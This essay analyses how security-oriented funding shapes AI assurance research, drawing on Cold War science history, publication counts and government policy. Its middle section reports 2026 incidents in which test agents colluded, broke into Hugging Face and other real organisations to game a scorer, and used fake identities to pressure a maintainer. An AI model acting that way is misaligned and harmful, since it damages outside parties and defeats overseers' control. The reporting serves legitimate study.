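Two points probably do apply. The first is lock-in, which would matter if tightly specified contracts kept researchers returning to the same sponsor with the same kind of problem. The second is that tight specification removes a safeguard. Applicants in an open contest can propose work on something the agency left out of its definition of the problem, whereas applicants to GARD had to raise accuracy under attack. AI Forge falls somewhere between an open contest and GARD, since DARPA chose the challenges but let the teams decide how to measure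 success.

### Physics with a single patron

In the historical cases, sponsors provided a much larger share of the field's funding. In *Cold War Classroom*, Kaiser (2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's finding that the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954.

Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that military funding changed the content of physics. He studied the field that produced the laser and its microwave forerunner, the maser. He thought physicists kept believing they were independent while military support turned them towards the techniques and devices that the armed services wanted. On this account, physicists came to find the sponsored problems interesting, so the sponsors did not need to give orders.

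Another historian, Daniel Kevles, replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that to say military money distorted physics is to assume the subject had a proper course it would otherwise have followed. Kevles thought there was no such course to point to, because physics was whatever physicists did.

Kevles's objection weakens the charge that sponsors distort research more than it weakens the claim that they steer it. Sponsors steer research if people would have done different work without the money, even if that work would have been no better or purer. The objection also has less force when a problem needs solving regardless of what researchers prefer. If AI agents pursue goals that nobody intended, the people who rely on them will suffer whether or not an unsponsored field would have studied the problem. A critic of defence funding could therefore accept everything Kevles wrote and still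 complain that this problem is neglected.

Evidence against Forman came later, from the fields he had used as his main example. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) uses papers by physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics to show that the people who built military devices were working on fundamental questions at the same time. For these physicists, at least, military work did not displace fundamental research.

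I find this persuasive about established physicists but less so about their students, who may have learned to build devices without ever taking up the foundations of quantum theory. Similarly, in AI assurance, a professor with several grants can keep a side interest in misalignment, while a doctoral student on a backdoor project has only one thesis to write. A study of professors alone would miss this effect on students.

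Forman and his critics also lacked a comparison group, which archival research could not supply. The military provided 98% of the money, so there were hardly any physicists without military funding. AI research has many sponsors, so it is less vulnerable to any one of them, and the effect of each is easier to measure.

### What the Navy left alone at the bottom of the sea

In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes examines American oceanography in the second half of the twentieth century, when the US Navy paid for most of it. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the partnership as fruitful. Oreskes's examples include both discoveries the money made possible and questions it left unanswered.

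The Navy wanted to know how to salvage objects lost at sea and how sound travels underwater, because submarines hunt and hide by sound. The BSPS review of the book *Science on a Mission* reports that researchers had to fit deep-sea work to the Navy's "mission profile". At the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, scientists argued over whether Navy money favoured applied work at the expense of basic science. Yet the research, which the Navy helped to fund for its own narrow purposes, also led to a major discovery that nobody had specified in advance: hydrothermal vents, which are openings in the sea floor that release hot water.

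Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* reports that the marine scientist Frederick Aldrich wanted to look for the giant squid in 1965 with Alvin, a crewed submersible that the Navy paid for, but the Navy had more urgent uses for deep-sea research than studying squid. Japanese scientists took the first underwater pictures of a live giant squid in 2004.

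It is hard to say whether sponsors help or harm neglected subjects, as the case of the submersible Alvin shows. Without the Navy, Alvin might not have existed. But the Navy also decided how to use it, so squid went unstudied even though Alvin could have served both the Navy and squid research. AI assurance programmes about attackers have also produced instruments, such as GARD's testbed and TrojAI's thousands of test models, which may help researchers who study something else if they can get and adapt them. TrojAI's models would help less than a submersible, though, because their answer key records only planted faults.

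Secrecy was a separate problem. Oreskes titled one chapter "Stymied by Secrecy: Harry Hess and Seafloor Spreading", according to the bookseller NHBS. Hess was a geologist who proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges. Scientists can't build on relevant measurements that the Navy has classified. DARPA expects AI Forge teams to publish under permissive licences, so its university research should suffer less from secrecy. Work on classified systems may suffer just as much, and counts of published papers will not include it.

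In Lampoon's interview *Naomi Oreskes Science on a Mission*, Oreskes warned that a field with a single funder risks blind spots. She linked the "significant ignorance" of Cold War oceanography to its dependence on the Navy. Her warning applies to AI assurance only as far as defence agencies dominate the funding. They do not appear to dominate it as a whole, since many companies and foundations pay for AI safety research, but they could still dominate one area, such as the detection of planted backdoors.

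A historian also chooses which cases to tell. Every sponsor turns down good ideas, so a historian could list neglected questions for any of them. To show that the Navy neglected more questions than a civilian agency would have, someone would need to examine a civilian agency's rejected ideas in the same way.

### Attackers outnumber misalignment, or the reverse

Several studies have counted published AI research by topic, which shows what the field works on but not whether sponsors influence it. The newest, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers every paper that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as being about AI safety. The number rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though one of that year's three conferences had not yet taken place.

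The model also put each safety paper into one of 17 subdomains. Interpretability was the largest, with 657 papers (28%). It belongs to neither the attack side nor the misalignment side, since a researcher might examine a model's internals to find a planted backdoor, a wrong goal or an ordinary fault. The table groups some of the other subdomains both narrowly and broadly. The grouping is an interpretation, and the percentages are shares of all 2,328 safety papers.

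| Grouping | Subdomains included | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, narrow | Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Attackers, broad | The same, with red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 34% |
| Misalignment, narrow | Scheming and deception, control, model organisms | 48 | 2% |
| Misalignment, broad | The same, with alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations | 696 | 30% |

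"Control" here probably means limiting the harm a system could do even if it were trying to do harm, which is narrower than DARPA's usage. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it, and "scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check.

The ratio of attacker papers to misalignment papers depends on how broadly each group is defined. A critic of defence funding could compare the broad attacker count with the narrow misalignment count and get 16 to 1, while a defender could reverse the choice and find more than two misalignment papers for every attacker paper. The broad misalignment group certainly includes too much, because "alignment training" can cover routine work on making chatbots follow instructions. Some papers in the broad attacker group may not belong there either, since a red team may test whether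 a model misbehaves on its own. The safest conclusion is that papers aimed directly at systems with hidden or unintended goals are rare at these conferences. They may not be rare elsewhere, because safety researchers publish much of this work as preprints, reports and blog posts.

Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023 while two defence programmes, GARD and TrojAI, were still running. The programmes therefore did not keep robustness in first place. The size of their effect is hard to judge from this, because language models were changing the whole field in those years and robustness might have fallen sooner without the programmes.

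The model probably put most of the older robustness work under another heading, for truthfulness, reliability and explanation. Gilmer and colleagues had dozens of papers on altered inputs to review in 2018, yet the count includes only nine safety papers of any kind from the 2019 conferences. If the model had counted every paper on altered images as AI safety, robustness would have had a much larger share, especially in the early years.

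The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI safety far more broadly. Its *How we define AI safety* includes research meant to ensure that AI systems work as intended in real conditions, with few harmful side effects. This covers altered inputs, alignment, bias, explanation and user training. The resulting counts are large, but they can't be broken down into separate shares for robustness and misalignment.

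ETO counts articles on adversarial machine learning separately. The next table combines figures from ETO's *AI safety* and *Adversarial machine learning*, both for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The world totals are estimates, calculated from the article counts and global shares that ETO gives for the leading countries.

| | AI safety | Adversarial machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| World total, estimated | about 56,000 | about 33,000 |
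| Articles with American authors | 11,829 | 6,064 |
| Growth in American articles | 66% | −9% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 6,772 | 8,984 |
| Growth in Chinese articles | 365% | 105% |

ETO sorts articles for the two pages separately, so an article can appear on both, and one on adversarial methods might not count as safety research. Dividing the second total by the first gives 59%, but this is not the share of safety research that concerns attackers.

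The US government ran two large programmes on attacks against AI in this period, GARD and TrojAI, yet American output on such attacks fell by 9% while output on AI safety as a whole rose by 66%. If defence money had drawn many American researchers towards studying attacks, one would expect the opposite. This is the best evidence in the counts that such an effect, if it exists, is small across the country. It is still weak evidence, because the programmes funded only a limited number of teams and American output might have fallen further without them. The category may also include papers on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images that involves no attacker, and interest in those declined when better image generators appeared.

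ETO's *Documentation* reports that ETO staff judged about 73% of the articles the classifier labels as safety research to be correctly labelled, and that the classifier finds about 80% of the safety articles it should. These errors partly cancel, so if the same rates held for all 56,000 articles, the true number would be around 51,000. But when two people labelled the same 256 articles, they agreed on only 75% of them, so part of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about what counts as AI safety research.

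Changes between editions also make trends hard to interpret. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research, and 30% of them had American authors. The American share in the current edition is 21%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO has since improved its records of where authors work, which may account for much of the drop.

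An older study came closer to separating the problems. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for groups of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Reward learning addresses misspecification directly, because the system works out what its objective should be instead of receiving one from the developer. Acharya's (2022) summary of the study reports eight groups with a significant amount of reward-learning research. However, CSET describes robustness as concerning the quality and reliability of outcomes, which covers breakdowns as well as attacks. CSET adds that AI safety includes more than these three areas.

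ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists notable groups from the same period that cover data poisoning, fairness, explanation, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. None of these topics is mainly about unintended goals, which is consistent with the narrow count of conference papers.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, relies on human judgement about a smaller body of work. They searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers, then followed citations to find papers the search had missed. For each paper, they asked which risks it addressed and what remedies it proposed. This suits this section's question better than sorting by labels such as "robustness". But focusing on peer-reviewed work leaves out much research on misalignment, for the same reason the conference count does. Neither of their two research questions covers who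 funded the work.

### Following the money through the acknowledgements

Researchers usually thank their sponsors in print, which makes it possible to link topics to funders. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* partly does this. It searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of safety organisations and funders, and found a confirmed link in about 600. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded AI safety research, was acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder in ten. The published ranking covers only philanthropic funders and does not break their papers down by subdomain.

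Only 150 of the 954 retrievable papers from 2026 had a link to any organisation on the study's list. DARPA, IARPA or the Office of Naval Research may have funded some of the others. The code and data are public, so someone could add those names to the search and produce a table of topics by funder fairly quickly.

*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky et al., 2021) matched six funding organisations to groups of related papers across AI as a whole. China's national science foundation supported the largest share of AI research in the world, while NSF and the European Research Council concentrated more on fast-growing subjects. But funders may have followed researchers into subjects that were already growing. A table of safety topics by funder would have the same weakness. If most DARPA-funded papers concerned attackers, DARPA could have moved researchers to that subject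 or chosen people who already worked on it.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare winners with applicants who narrowly missed, both before and after the funding decision. GARD is a suitable case because it started in 2019, long enough ago to see what its researchers did next. The winners can be identified from the funding acknowledgements in their papers, but DARPA would have to supply the list of unsuccessful applicants, as the NIH helped Myers assemble his data.

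The study should then count all of each researcher's papers, including those that do not mention DARPA. Papers that acknowledge GARD will be about attacks because the contract required it, so any loss would show up in the researcher's other work. People who do not know which researchers won funding should sort the papers into categories they fixed in advance, because the choice between narrow and broad categories can reverse the result.

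Let *W* be the average number of papers a year on unintended goals among winners and *L* the same average among applicants who narrowly missed. The estimated effect of the award is

$$\Delta=(W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}})-(L_{\text{after}}-L_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose winners go from 0.5 papers a year on unintended goals to 0.6, while similar people who didn't win go from 0.5 to 1.0. Then Δ is −0.4. The winners wrote more of these papers than before, but fewer than they would have without the award, judging by the others. Someone who looked only at the winners would wrongly conclude that the award increased this work.

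The example also shows how many researchers the study would need. If papers appear at random at these average rates, and the study covers four years before the award and four after, an effect of −0.4 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 15 researchers in each group, but would clearly pass it with 60. A real study would need even more researchers because members of one team write papers together, so GARD alone may be too small. Adding TrojAI's teams would help.

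The "before" figures for GARD would be close to zero. The three conferences had only nine safety papers of any kind in 2019, so the programme can't have pulled many people out of misalignment research published there. Any effect would have come later. The number of safety papers at those conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, when GARD was in its last years and its researchers still had work to deliver. If the contracts kept them busy, they should have entered the new research on unintended goals later than the applicants DARPA turned down.

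## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents were the intruders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No hostile party had sent them. GARD and TrojAI had treated AI systems as the targets of attacks, not as attackers. Together with smaller incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, the intrusion raises the question of whether researchers can study attacks and unintended goals separately.

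### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent was told to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, using only one specified weakness. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off safeguards it uses in its products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

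Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

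According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

### What the agents were after

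Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They had already worked out the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They hoped information held at Hugging Face would help them evade this check. OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

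OpenAI gives a somewhat different motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Both motives may have played a part, and in either case the agents were trying to get a passing score. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would stop agents that are looking for them but do little about agents that already have them and are trying to deceive the scorer. Nobody has suggested that the agents were trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

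In their written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. This doesn't show what a typical agent would do, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of those on the board had gone looking for a way to cheat. At least one agent refused after reasoning that the activity was malicious, according to a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

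Impossible tasks clearly contributed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On those figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Training contributed too. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as they progressed. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library copied the original instead, and the training process rewarded it. This is the misspecification that Skalse and colleagues describe, because the reward depended on the result, not on how the agent obtained it.

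### What remains uncertain

Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but can't rule out that the model misled them. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, which may have made the investigators' account too charitable. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small tests. For reasons the investigators don't know, many of the agents under review, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so it is unclear whether they would have managed to fool the scorer.

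The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for inquiries that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs. OpenAI's own analysis is the main evidence on how training led to the behaviour in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the METR report, although Wijk and colleagues state that they disclose any removal of information important to their conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence that accident investigators have.

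### The breaches at Anthropic and the British test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six runs. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that supplies such tests.

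The three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data, and in all four of its runs it continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The third, an internal research model, stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Meta disclosed a similar breach by its Muse Spark 1.1 model, again after a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

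The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cyber challenge in July. In ten of these attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

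Mythos 5 acted outside its remit in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online, so this rate is not reliable. We also can't compare it with Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 runs, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

### Were these just badly configured tests?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. OpenAI does call the Hugging Face intrusion misaligned behaviour, but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents. In OpenAI's later experiments, running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce their tendency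 to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If the set-up matters that much, developers might only need to fix their tests.

This explanation fits most of Anthropic's cases fairly well, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has not chosen to harm anyone real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic writes that the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the exercise, but in its detailed account Anthropic reports that reasoning for only two of the four runs.

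The main reply is that a bad set-up may give an agent a motive and an opportunity to break the rules, but does not determine whether it will. AISI found that impossible tasks did not fully explain the behaviour, since in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Out-Law notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, so clearer instructions might have helped in Britain. But OpenAI had told its agents to use only one weakness, and they put great effort into getting round that rule. The behaviour also began outside hacking tests. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database left a note asking other agents for the file. People will also ask deployed agents to do impossible things, often without realising it.

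One of the METR report's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which reposted the piece, suggested the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete their tasks and found concealment useful. I think that is probably right, but it doesn't mean the agents were aligned. Anthropic looked for a goal that a model had brought to the task from elsewhere, and none of these reports shows one. But misalignment also includes pursuing a passing score by any available means when the developer wanted an honest attempt.

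### Sorting the cases

The table classifies the incidents by the three sources of failure. The classification is an interpretation, and it leaves out Meta's case because too little is known about what the model did.

| Case | Hostile outsider | Breakdown in the set-up | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | None | Impossible tasks and weak isolation | Yes, a passing score by any means |
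| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | None | Internet open by mistake | Possibly, since it continued against a target it knew was real |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | None | Internet open by mistake | Unclear, since it decided it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's internal model | None | Internet open by mistake | Little sign, since it stopped |
| The agents in AISI's test | None | Some faulty task instructions | Probably, though AISI is unsure what they took to be real |

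None of the incidents required an enemy attack, and all involved some fault in the set-up. Only the Hugging Face case is strong evidence of an unintended goal, because the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules and OpenAI found training rewards that encouraged similar behaviour.

Research on defending against attackers could still have helped. The agents joined the attack after reading messages from other agents, and resisting harmful instructions in an input is a standard problem in adversarial robustness. A defence designed against a human enemy's instructions might also have worked against these messages.

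### What a security response missed

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took control of a service that supplied software to OpenAI's tests. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided that the run could continue. After the service failed on 4 July, security staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were again communicating and using the internet.

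The repairs in July were reasonable security work. However, OpenAI treated the agents like outside intruders by removing their access, and then launched more of them with the same kind of task. It didn't ask why agents with no hostile operator had attacked its systems. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

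IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. Both criticisms are fair. A faster response would have ended the intrusion sooner, but it would not have changed what the model had learned in training. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

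Studying only the agents' goals would also have left a gap. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the compromise extended. Their report explains why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face but isn't meant to explain why OpenAI failed to contain them. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents wanted, and Hugging Face stopped them without needing to know their motive.

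OpenAI's technical report has separate sections on lessons for security and for alignment. The security lessons include a warning that hostile groups may soon use similar collections of agents. That concern is sensible, but it shifts the focus back to enemies, although no enemy was involved in the incident.

### How governments responded

The US government had begun to emphasise security testing before the July incidents, so they can't have caused that shift. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in deciding which models qualify. Before the incidents, officials also told CAISI, the civilian centre that tests models,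 to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

OpenAI first announced the event on 21 July as a "security incident" and filed the announcement under "Security" (OpenAI, 2026). Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The American response mostly treated the event as a security matter. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reported that the White House was monitoring a cybersecurity incident. According to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), two members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger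 human life or the economy, a power that could be useful whatever caused the danger.

On 4 August, the White House met AI companies to discuss how the government would review models before release (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Semafor describes the subject as the cybersecurity risks of advanced models and notes that the White House didn't plan to publish the details. The review might include tests of whether agents exceed their instructions, but outsiders can't check whether it does. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). According to KEYT, by late August some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, and CAISI could no longer attend meetings between agencies.

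These measures concern testing, access and emergency powers. As reported, none commissions research into why the agents attacked. DARPA's second list of AI Forge challenges does include keeping agents within authorised bounds, but DARPA has not publicly linked that challenge to the intrusion.

The British response was more mixed. AISI is studying its own incident as both a cybersecurity and an alignment problem, and it plans an independent review by METR. It advises businesses to follow conventional security practice, in line with guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. This is reasonable, since a business can improve its own defences but can't change how a developer trains a model.

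Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the White House formed an AI task force in October without the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defence. On 14 October, Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the administration for safety standards and for more rigorous tests of security threats and "sandbox evasion", meaning a model's escape from its test environment (Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A test for sandbox evasion might have caught OpenAI's agents, but it would have missed the agent that tried to deceive an open-source maintainer during AISI's test, because AISI had allowed that agent to use the internet and it never tried to leave its sandbox.

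## The case that a security framing brings money and lasts

Governments responded to the July incidents mostly through security bodies, and there is a practical argument for putting safety research there too. A new government often cancels work it associates with the last one, but its armed forces and intelligence agencies still need reliable systems. So if researchers describe safety work as security, the argument goes, it should keep its budget, staff, access to AI companies and legal standing through a change of government.

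For anyone worried about misalignment, the argument needs a further step, because the work that survives must include research on unintended goals. Let *B* be a programme's budget, *p* the chance that it survives a change of government, and *s* the share of its work that concerns unintended goals. The money that the subject can expect after the change is

$$E = p\,B\,s.$$

In an invented example, a civilian programme that studies only unintended goals has £10 million and an even chance of survival, so its *E* is £5 million. A security programme with £20 million and a 90% chance of survival has an *E* of only £3.6 million if it spends a fifth of its budget on unintended goals. It would have to spend about 28% to match the civilian programme. Supporters argue that a security framing raises *p* and *B*, which can be true even if research on unintended goals gains nothing.

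### Britain changes one word

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) reports that the science department wanted the name to reflect serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

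Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias in AI applications from the institute's scope. Both sides may have been right if the institute's scientists kept their projects while ministers ruled out a subject others had hoped the institute would study.

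The institute's grants for alignment grew after it dropped the word "safety" from its name. It kept research on unintended goals when it dropped bias, even though all the government's examples involve a person who wants to do harm. The research agenda it published in May 2025 included both control and alignment. In July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend, with £15 million from the government and partners such as Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026, further partners, including OpenAI, had helped raise the fund to about £27 million, and the institute had chosen a first group of 60 projects. Before the renaming, its main grant scheme had been an £8.5 million fund for systemic safety, which concerns how society can withstand the effects of AI.

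This is the best evidence that a security body can support work on misalignment, but much weaker evidence that the new name protected that work. The institute survived Britain's last change of governing party, in July 2024, when it still had "safety" in its name. The only comparable test since the renaming has been Andy Burnham's succession as prime minister in July 2026, which left Labour in office.

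Funding has continued under Burnham. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the money under "AI Security" but doesn't give the number of years it covers. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British figure. That implies about $80 million (£60 million) a year for the British institute, so the new money equals about two years of its budget.

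The institute also has supporters outside government. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for more money for it before the Budget, and counts the increase as a win in *Budget Bytes* (2026). techUK puts total funding for AI security at more than £415 million, of which 29% goes to the institute and the rest to biosecurity and cyber defence. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

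None of these figures shows how much goes to research on unintended goals. The Treasury says the institute's £120 million pays for testing, research and technical standards, which could cover any of the failures that assurance deals with. If a tenth went to alignment, that would be £12 million, almost as much as the Alignment Project had at its launch.

The institute's advice to ministers is better evidence about its priorities. Its directors wrote to Burnham in November, and the institute published their letter as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying of current safety techniques that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They also thought, with great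 uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee. He then proposed an international agreement, which he called a compact on AI safety. Its first aim, in the words of 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, is that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong". That is close to a plain description of alignment and oversight. So a body with "security" in its name got the problem before a prime minister.

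Twenty-one months after it became a security body, the institute still depended on companies' cooperation. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He would hardly need to ask if the institute had the legal power to demand their models.

### Three names for an American centre

The American AI Safety Institute did go through a change of governing party. The Biden administration created it within NIST, and Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) quotes the platform, which called the order dangerous and said it imposed "radical left-wing ideas". With "safety" in its name, the institute looked like an obvious target.

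In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A presentation by NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and Lutnick's department was suspicious of both terms. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that censorship and regulation had operated "under the guise of national security". But in the same announcement the department promised to keep commercial systems secure to national-security standards. A security framing evidently does not protect work from a government that thinks its opponents have misused the term.

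Still, the centre survived. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the decision on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He saw it as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties and from industry.

The centre's access to companies supports that reading. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that these built on earlier agreements, which the centre had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements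 allowed testing in classified settings, which a civilian safety office would probably have found harder to arrange.

In February 2025, the AI Safety Institute announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. The partnership has continued through two changes to the institute's name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes their first joint benchmark, released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work, and Scale tested about 30 models on it. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. This is useful work on misuse, but it addresses danger from the person asking the question rather than from a misaligned model.

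It can be hard to compare a group's work before and after a renaming. NIST's consortium of outside organisations had grown from about 200 members to about 280 when NIST took "safety" out of the consortium's name at the end of May 2026. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't tell what it gave up, if anything.

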